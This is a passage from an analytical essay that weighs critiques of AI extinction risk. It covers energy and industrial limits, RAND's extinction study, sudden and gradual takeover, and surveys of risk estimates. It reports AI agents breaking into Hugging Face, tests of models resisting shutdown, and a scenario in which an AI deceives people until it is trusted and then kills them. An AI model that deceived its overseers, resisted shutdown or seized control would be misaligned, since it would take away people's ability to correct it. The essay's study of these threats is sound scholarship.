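| The same, with arithmetic corrected and a thousandfold saving | 2.4 × 10^11 W | 2.4 × 10^17 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, current server | 1.2 kW | 1.2 GW | 9.6 TW |

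Even in the bottom row, a machine that had to outthink everyone alive would need eight times the generating capacity of the United States, which would be a serious obstacle. But most of those 8 billion people would not be working on how to stop an AI, and outthinking a million specialists would take only 1.2 gigawatts. If Carlsmith's estimate is a hundred times too low, outthinking the specialists would take 120 gigawatts, which nobody could supply quickly or secretly.

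Stiefel and Coggan could reply that hacking and mathematics are limited domains, and that they had already declined to count success in such domains as equivalent to human intelligence. Their example of a task beyond the AI of 2023 was building a footpath, which today's robots would probably still struggle to do. But the five-step argument can be restated in terms of particular dangerous abilities, and the energy equation gives no reason to think AI can't have those.

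### Room for better chips

Ho and colleagues explain why real chips use so much more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times the minimum energy to avoid flipping by accident, and even a simple multiplication switches dozens of transistors. Charging the wires between them takes even more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10^−13 joules, roughly 200 million times Landauer's minimum, and shrinking the wires has barely changed the energy needed per centimetre. Transistors also leak current when idle.

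Ho and colleagues estimate that the present kind of chip could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 very low-precision operations per joule, based on the minimum energy needed for each process in the chip. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Reaching it would take between seven and eight more doublings, or about 21 years at one doubling every 2.7 years. The estimate excludes reversible computing, which would need a very different design.

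Forethought uses this figure as one part of a larger estimate:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | about 10^2 | Ho and colleagues |
| Any chips up to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 | Ten erasures per operation |
| Software | about 10^12 | Comparison with human learning, plus a guess at how far the brain could be improved on |
| More chips, with energy from Earth | about 10^5 | AI's share of electricity rising 100-fold, and solar power raising energy supply 3,000-fold |

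Multiplying the gains from software, the best possible chips and Earth's energy gives a factor of about 10^23. Forethought calls its note rough and deliberately ignores regulation and other human constraints, so this figure is a ceiling, not a forecast. Software contributes the most, twelve powers of ten, but its estimate has the weakest basis and doesn't come from any physical law. About five of the twelve come from comparing an extrapolated model with a human lifetime of learning, and the other seven are the middle of a range from four to ten. Software still matters most for how much warning people would get, because improving it doesn't require building a factory.

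### How fast machines could build machines

Robots, chips and power stations take energy and machinery to build. The energy payback time of a solar panel is the time it takes to generate as much energy as went into making it. Even if all the energy from solar panels goes into making more panels, their number can't double in less than about 0.69 times the payback time. Large solar farms now have an energy payback time of about a year, so they could double about every eight months at best.

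The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Economists use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. If machinery worth 100 can produce new machinery worth 80 a year, after replacing what wears out, the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months.

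In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American tables for 402 industries to calculate how quickly the economy could double if robots and computers replaced all the workers. The answer was about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The economy grows more slowly today mainly because it can't manufacture workers, so extra factories would have no one to run them.

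A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Power stations, mines and factories take longer to pay for themselves, so they limit the pace of growth more than robots do. Oil would also run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to double in closer to two years at today's costs.

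Better methods could speed this up. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* removes the buildings and services that exist only for human workers, among other changes. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that some of those changes would cut the doubling time to about seven months. Part 4 also sketches a solar power system with very thin panels that last only one year. It could double in about 16 days, even counting its factories and supply delays. But the system depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the figure covers only energy. Binder acknowledges that robots and chips have longer supply chains and might slow overall growth.

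Chips are the weakest part of the case. A commenter on Part 1 argued that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the machinery an automated economy needs, but had not investigated the question in detail. Chips could still be a bottleneck despite their small share, because an AI can't run without them.

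The calculation also assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and Binder writes that current systems aren't close to that. Partial automation weakens the result less than one might expect, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

### How much time people would have

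Growth could not reach its maximum rate immediately, because today's factories mostly make consumer goods and there are few robots. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The time available depends heavily on whether people help. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes an automated sector that reinvests all its output while investors add money from the ordinary economy:

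dK/dt = gK + I

Suppose the sector's machinery doubles every year through its own growth, and outside investors add 5% of the economy's annual output each year. The sector would own machinery worth a full year of the economy's output after about 3.9 years. An AI that started in secret with 0.001% of a year's output, and got no more help, would need 16.6 years to reach the same size at the same doubling time.

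| Conditions | Doubling time | With 5% invested every year | Alone, from 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-electric economy, today's costs | 2 years | 6.0 years | 33 years |
| American methods of 2017 | 1 year | 3.9 years | 17 years |
| Present technology, reorganised for robots | 7 months | 2.8 years | 10 years |
| Whole economy as fast as the thin-panel solar design | 16 days | 4 months | 9 months |

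The target is arbitrary, and an AI that only had to keep itself running might need much less. But in every row except the last, a secret build-up would take a decade or more, and mines and power stations are hard to hide. This supports Mueller's view that a machine could not quickly acquire an industrial base against human opposition.

Limits on how fast machines can be built offer less protection if people build the machines themselves for profit. People would then have a few years to react, and might not see the buildup as a warning. Binder also points out that a country with a two-year lead and a one-year doubling time would have four times its rival's production, so either country would lose ground if it stopped to check whether its AI could be trusted.

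The delay applies only to construction. Better software could make an AI much more capable on existing chips without any new robots, and an AI could use the weapons, laboratories and networks that people have already built.

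## How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI that turned existing weapons on people could kill a great many of them. Causing extinction would be much harder, because the AI would have to kill everyone, including people who live very far from any likely target.

In "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (May 2025), Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, examined this last step of the five-step argument. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a conclusive extinction threat from AI. One good scenario would refute this, so they looked for one, asking whether an AI could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being.

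### RAND's three cases

The team doesn't think nuclear weapons would kill everyone. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. Some farmland would stay usable, and the survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

The team considered pandemics more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To get below 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The last people would also be much harder to reach than the first victims, because by then everyone would know about the disease and many communities would have cut themselves off. The team saw this isolation as the key obstacle, but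 still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat because they thought an AI could probably overcome the other difficulties.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that an AI could make the whole Earth uninhabitable if it got these gases produced on a large scale and evaded international monitoring.

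The hypothesis held up poorly in two of the three cases. Vermeer and his coauthors found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but did not rule it out. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

The study's obvious gap is that a superintelligent AI might think of another method. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, complains in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that people already worry about. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The request is reasonable, since a method nobody can describe isn't evidence of anything. Still, RAND's list can cover only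 some of what is possible, and RAND judges each method separately, although an AI could use several at once.

### The four requirements

To kill everyone, an AI would have to meet all four of the team's requirements. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to carry on without people.

The requirement that an AI be able to keep operating without people is the furthest from being met. Vermeer includes it because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to kill the survivors. An AI that needed people to run power stations would lose its electricity partway through. If extinction came at all, it would therefore probably come only after machines could run an economy by themselves.

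It is more doubtful that an AI would need extinction as an objective. People wiped out the passenger pigeon without aiming to; hunters wanted to sell the meat, and farmers wanted the land under the forests. An AI with no interest in human survival might similarly destroy what people need to live. RAND could answer that people, unlike pigeons, would organise a defence. This is a good answer for as long as people are able to defend themselves. An AI in full control of the physical world could cause extinction through neglect, but one that still faced opposition would probably have to be trying to cause it.

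### Does anyone explain the path?

Marcus thinks that people who warn of extinction haven't faced these difficulties. In his September 2026 essay, he grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent, want to take over the world, and can't be unplugged. Those who warn of extinction would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he says he has never seen any of them do so "with nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of humanity's end weak and unconvincing. He also says they underrate humanity and are in effect predicting the biggest war in history.

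RAND's findings support Pinker (2026) on how hard it would be to kill everyone. But published paths to extinction do exist, and his essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one of the best known. It is one of the endings of "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, more than a year before the essay. In this ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It delivers cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become "too much of an impediment", it kills them. The scenario even accounts for the few who escape at first, in bunkers and submarines.

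Pinker, a psychologist who has long been sceptical of such stories, quotes this one to question it. The story describes the killing in only a couple of sentences, so Marcus could fairly deny that it meets his standard. But it contains all four of RAND's requirements, in the right order. It also avoids the great war Marcus has in mind, because the AI attacks people who have come to trust it and whose work it no longer needs. The story therefore mostly explains how the AI gets into that position.

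People asked to explain how AI could kill everyone often reply that they don't need to, just as an amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But this holds only if the grandmaster has enough pieces to win. A grandmaster with only a king can't checkmate anyone, and AI may be in a similar position in RAND's nuclear case. A warning of extinction therefore needs some account of the means, though not every step.

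Marcus is worried about AI in general. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later one-line statement about the risk of extinction. Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that he expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation insufficient. He rejects the prospect of annihilation, but people could lose control of their future without being annihilated.

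### Takeover before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND studied the wrong step. It argues that the hard step is the takeover, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, the Observatory argues, an AI could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

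In RAND's example, humanity survives even though 99.99% of people die. The Observatory describes a country losing its independence with 0.01% dead, a share that would be about a million people in today's world population.

But the comparison makes takeover look easier than it is. The bombing led to surrender because Germany had already invaded with an army and clearly could bomb other Dutch cities. The death toll therefore shows how little force a conqueror may have to use, but doesn't measure how much it must have available. An AI would first have to acquire comparable force, which again raises the questions about weapons, workers and factories. The occupation also ended after five years because the Allies defeated Germany. If an AI took over the whole world, no outside power would be left to defeat it.

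A commenter on the Observatory's post objected that it "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The reply was that control makes killing everyone easier, because a ruler can turn one part of a population against another, as rulers have done in many genocides, and that an AI would have billions of years to do it.

The commenter is right about what RAND set out to study, and the Observatory's argument doesn't refute RAND's answer. But the overall chance of extinction has two parts:

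P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction with no takeover)

RAND's work is mostly about the direct route, in which AI causes extinction without first taking over. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 4%, that half of all takeovers end in extinction, and that the chance of extinction without a takeover is 0.1%. The total chance of extinction is then 2.1%, and proving the direct route impossible would reduce it only to 2%. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons, which would help most against the direct route and less against an AI that people had already put in charge.

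The middle term, the chance that a takeover leads to extinction, gets surprisingly little attention in this exchange. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but calls it "more controversial" whether this would mean extinction. One reason for doubt is that an AI might give up very little by sparing people. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But an AI still confined to Earth would want the land and energy that people use. Even a tiny loss is a reason to get rid of people if the AI gives their survival no weight, and people might also build a rival to it.

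The claim that an AI would stay in control for billions of years is also doubtful, because it assumes that the AI never loses power. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have only about a 5% chance of lasting three centuries. That might be enough time to kill everyone, but if the AI does not aim to do so, losing control to it is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent.

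### If disempowerment counts

The difficulties RAND found are a serious obstacle to human extinction, at least until machines can manage without people. But many of those difficulties no longer matter if "existential threat" also covers permanent disempowerment, because an AI that controlled the world's industry and weapons would not need to hunt down 800,000 people on remote islands.

People also use "loss of control" for events that are far from permanent. A different RAND team, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Such a failure might last only an afternoon. OpenAI's agents arguably came close to meeting this definition when they broke into Hugging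 Face in July 2026, and people stopped them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, an AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

People could also lose control permanently in two quite different ways. In a sudden takeover, AI seizes power from people who are trying to keep it. In a gradual loss of control, people give up their influence a little at a time, without any AI having to seize it. RAND's four requirements apply very differently to these two cases.

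| RAND's requirement | Killing everyone directly | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Necessary | Unnecessary, since wanting control is enough | Unnecessary, and no AI even has to want control |
| Control of key physical systems | Necessary | Necessary | People hand it over |
| Winning help and staying hidden | Necessary | Necessary until the takeover succeeds | Mostly unnecessary, since AIs do what their owners ask |
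| Carrying on without people | Necessary | Unnecessary while people still work for the AI | Arrives through automation |

### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for the gradual route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They ask why economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they think dependence is a larger part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Even tyrannies have needed people to keep them going, which has limited how badly they could treat everyone.

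If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would end. A company that kept people closely involved in its decisions would lose out to one that didn't. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought. These changes would reinforce one another, because companies that gained from automation could spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion.

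Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of income fell to a tenth of the total, they would be twice as rich as before, but nine-tenths of the economy would serve something other than people. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. If AI companies in the same economy bid up the price of land and energy until food cost ten times as much, people's doubled income would buy only a fifth as much food as before. At the extreme, people could die out even if no AI intended to harm them.

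This argument does not need the second of the five steps, at least as Mueller understands it, because every AI involved could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Mueller's assurance that computer scientists can reprogram a faulty machine therefore does not apply, since no machine is faulty. His comparison with laws and contracts is much more relevant, because societies would have to correct their own incentives.

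One could object that relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but live comfortably, isn't much of a catastrophe. Most people have almost no influence over the world economy today, and many would happily accept twice the income. But people as a group have a great deal of influence, and they would need it if things started to go wrong. Relative disempowerment is dangerous mainly because it removes people's protection against absolute disempowerment. Whether absolute disempowerment would lead to extinction is less certain. Kulveit and colleagues write only that extinction could plausibly follow, and a small population might be cheap to feed for as long as people or AIs chose to do it.

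### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He examines the one above and another by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses irreversibly. He argues that both rely heavily on feedback that only makes matters worse, and that people in them put up no serious opposition. In reality, he says, people would notice what was happening, form movements, demand laws and fight over the results. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

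This is close to Mueller's argument about negative feedback, and it's a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. It's less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that each means of resistance is also under pressure. For example, voters might use the state to protect jobs, while the companies replacing those jobs use their growing wealth to influence the state.

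Resistance wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk either. Jedlička expects major social conflict and thinks the worst disruption may come from people reacting to the expectation of AI that hasn't arrived. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Conflict might stop a gradual loss of control, or it might persuade a frightened government to hand its army to AI sooner.

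Much would depend on when people resisted. A general strike by people who do half the work in an economy would halt it within days, but if they did only a fiftieth of the work, their employers might barely notice. The correction Jedlička expects would therefore have to come fairly early, when most people were probably still getting richer and had the least reason to complain.

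## What it takes to call a threat implausible

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička has shown whether people will gradually lose control. Much of the wider debate is similarly unresolved, because refuting an argument for a catastrophe doesn't make the catastrophe unlikely. Suppose a man says it will rain tomorrow because his knee hurts. His neighbour can point out that knees don't predict the weather, but that doesn't change the chance of rain. She would need evidence about the weather to call rain unlikely.

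Many of the critics' points weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe without showing that one is unlikely. If "general intelligence" is undefined, or if the people who fear AI are imagining it as a living thing, then some reasons for expecting a catastrophe are bad ones. Other points are evidence that extinction is unlikely in the next few years, because an AI would depend on power-station crews, factories take time to build, and it would be difficult to reach everyone on Earth.

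### The burden of proof

Critics can reply that they don't need evidence of their own, because whoever makes a startling claim has to prove it. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, applies Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He is responding to the claim that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. If that were right, he notes, a newborn would have a greater than 10% chance of dying because of AI before middle school. He says people who ask how this would happen get only "hand-wavy extrapolation".

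Sagan's rule follows from the mathematics of probability, because how likely a claim is after new evidence depends heavily on how likely it was before. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and new evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The evidence raises the probability to only about 1%. If the claim had started at 1 in 10, the same evidence would have raised it to about 53%.

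An initial estimate of the risk depends on what people compare AI with. Thousands of new technologies have appeared and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests the risk is very low. But the arrival of a more capable species has often gone badly for other large animals, which suggests a higher risk. Someone might be 90% sure that the first comparison is right and think it implies a risk of 1 in 10,000. If they give the second comparison the remaining 10%, and it implies a risk of 1 in 5, their overall estimate is about 2%, nearly all of it from the second comparison.

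This is why ignorance doesn't justify a probability near zero, though it doesn't justify a high one either. If the second comparison deserved only a 0.1% chance of being right, the total would be about 0.03%, and anyone could make a wild story seem more probable by insisting that it deserves 10%. The burden of proof can't determine which weight is correct. It only determines who should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive, just as a court can acquit a defendant for lack of proof without showing that he is innocent.

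### Can anyone test the claim?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a related complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2023). He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. He says the answer he mostly gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

The prediction that AI will kill everyone is almost untestable. If it comes true, nobody will be left to record the result. Ten safe years would do little to settle the question, because someone who put the risk over that period at 10% still gave survival a 90% chance. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% gave survival a 99.9% chance, so surviving favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. The critics' prediction that there will be no catastrophe has the same problem.

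The separate steps in the argument for existential risk are easier to test than the whole. Researchers can check whether models resist shutdown, whether fixes to their behavior last and how well they break into networks. AI companies have also tried to define dangerous levels of capability, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking and Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These tests and thresholds make Andreessen's 2023 complaint that the risk is untestable weaker now than when he made it.

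Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some reason to think evidence could narrow the dispute. They used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, agree on the state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Evidence can settle such questions, though it might arrive too late to be useful.

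Some critics think there is already enough evidence to call the threat implausible. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or an untreatable, lethal misalignment in the sixty years since Good's paper. He answers the objection that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence by arguing that such a long absence should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

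He is right in principle, but how much the absence of clear signs should lower the probability of danger depends on how likely they were to have appeared by now. Suppose someone gives the dangerous hypothesis a 20% chance. If it implied a 95% chance of seeing clear signs by 2025, their absence should cut that to about 1%. If it implied only a 30% chance, the figure should fall to about 15%. For most of those sixty years, AI was so weak that people on both sides would have expected no signs.

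El Louadi also cites slowing progress. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. He finished the paper in November 2025. By August 2026, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither is an intelligence explosion or a lethal failure, but anyone who lowered their estimate of the risk because there were no signs of either should raise it somewhat when partial signs appear.

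### The arithmetic of the five steps

If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Two people who differ moderately about every step can therefore reach totals that differ tenfold. How someone divides up the argument can also mislead. If a critic split each step in two and gave each half an 80% chance, the total would fall from 33% to 11%, even though the threat was the same. Each half would need a chance of about 89% to keep the total the same.

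The steps aren't independent, because some of the same unknown facts affect several of them. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those five chances together gives about 3%, but the actual chance that all five happen is about 16%. Each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, so the second step has a 68% chance once the first has happened, and the fifth has about an 80% chance once the first four have happened.

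Dependence can also reduce the total risk, because an early, visible failure makes people more careful, as the Hugging Face break-in did at OpenAI. If AI systems show unintended goals while they are still weak, people are more likely to correct them in time.

Other routes to catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control or a person using AI to make a weapon, raise the total risk. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total of about 9%. But there can also be several routes to safety. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun has three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy's pessimistic argument is a single chain. In one of LeCun's arguments, personal AI assistants block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

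There is no agreed probability below which a catastrophe counts as implausible, but the table shows what two possible thresholds would require.

| Chance of each of four steps | Limit on the remaining step for a total below 1% | Limit for a total below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 30% | No limit needed | 12% |

To call the threat implausible, a critic who thinks most of the steps leading to it are fairly likely must think at least one is close to impossible. Alternatively, the critic can argue that every step is unlikely, at around 25% each, for a combined probability of 0.1%. Since 2025, such a low estimate has become harder to defend for the capability step.

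Extinction within the next few years would require a nearly impossible step, since an AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep it running. The critics have identified no such step for permanent loss of control over several decades. Mueller's claim that computer scientists can reprogram a faulty machine would be enough if it were almost always true, but the failed repairs at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 make that hard to believe. The critics have mostly shown that catastrophe on this longer timescale hasn't been proved likely.

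### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

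Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise go faster, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

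Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. His estimate is about what later systems might do if they improve themselves.

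Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting a number on existential risk from AI. He thinks a percentage from a company's alignment lead makes a personal judgement sound like a measurement. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them.

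He has a point, since a journalist who hears "10%" may well imagine a model behind it. But someone who leaves out the number is still making a judgement, and it is harder to argue with because "a serious risk" could mean 1% or 50%. "Implausible" is also a judgement about probability, and critics who use the word have no better data on extinctions than Hubinger has.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in Prospect that October, Ball thinks arguing about the numbers misses the point. He writes that the AI industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate". In his view, it has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a public culture poorly equipped to question technologists. People assume that those who build the technology must know best. When Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter could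 only respond with astonishment.

Ball explains well why so few people questioned the estimate, but his explanation is weaker as an argument about the risk. The chance that AI kills everyone doesn't depend on who started the conversation, and the industry didn't invent the fear. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### Surveys and forecasts

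Hubinger's estimate is high compared with those of most AI researchers, though they answered different questions. Grace has led the best-known survey of the field, run by the research group AI Impacts, four times, most recently in 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The 2024 results had still not been published in March 2026, according to a forecasting question on Mantic, so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

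In 2023 the survey polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (JLW Newsletter, 2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. DailyAI quotes Grace as saying most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity.

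| Who answered | When | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of AI | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
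| Hubinger alone | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, provide the best support for the critics. Spread evenly over the years, their estimate implies an annual risk about 200 times lower than Hubinger's. But their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and they underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and it happened in 2025. The high figure from AI safety specialists is skewed upward, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it.

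The format of a survey's questions also matters. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns, and only about 3% raised existential risk. That is a good measure of what worries researchers most, but it doesn't imply that the other 97% think the risk is zero. Similarly, few people would list a plane crash among their worries before a holiday, even though they think one is possible.

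AI Impacts' method has the opposite weakness, since asking about extinction prompts people to think about it. AI Impacts also gave a 100-year time limit to only some respondents. These surveys are fair evidence that many informed people don't dismiss the threat. But none of the respondents has a record of predicting anything similar, so the surveys are poor support for any particular percentage.

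### Do the people giving warnings profit from fear?

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. Messer writes in *The death of humanity* (2026) that everyone telling the story of human extinction "is selling you something". Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Marcus thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer, whatever the people who gave the warnings intended.

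Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture, makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone means them to. But he accepts that the risks can also be real, and that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising".

If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning alone is not evidence of the danger. This gives people a good reason to discount what chief executives say before a share sale. That reason applies less to Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, or to Hubinger, whose admission that his employer had no plan seems unlikely to attract investors. The share sales also can't explain why Good and Bostrom took the idea seriously years or decades earlier.

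The companies' profit motive also can't help anyone decide whether their warnings are true, because it would explain a denial equally well. If the companies had said that their products were perfectly safe, critics could have pointed to the same profits, as they did with tobacco companies.

The same test applies to people who dismiss the threat. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and strict rules on AI could cost it money. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In it, he questions the motives of those who disagree with him. LeCun has founded an AI company and would also gain if the public weren't afraid of AI. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments carefully, but they don't weaken Andreessen's questions about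 testing. Mueller, a professor, has no obvious commercial stake, but that doesn't make his argument that machines can be reprogrammed more likely to be true.

### Whose expertise counts?

Mueller's complaint that computer scientists are often poor judges of society is more useful, because it applies to only some steps of the argument. Cantrill notes that Coxon is no expert on critical infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to what people inside the companies believe, but not to whether they are right about the wider world.

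By the same reasoning, Hubinger is most credible when he says of his own job that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That statement bears directly on whether people could correct a misaligned AI. His 10% figure also depends on how armies, governments and diseases behave, which he has no special knowledge of.

LeCun has the same limitation when he says there is nothing to fear. Mueller studies institutions, which helps him judge how people would respond to a dangerous AI but gives him less authority on whether engineers could repair one. Nobody is an expert on all five steps, though the RAND team, which combined several fields, came closer than most.

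## What the critiques imply for regulation

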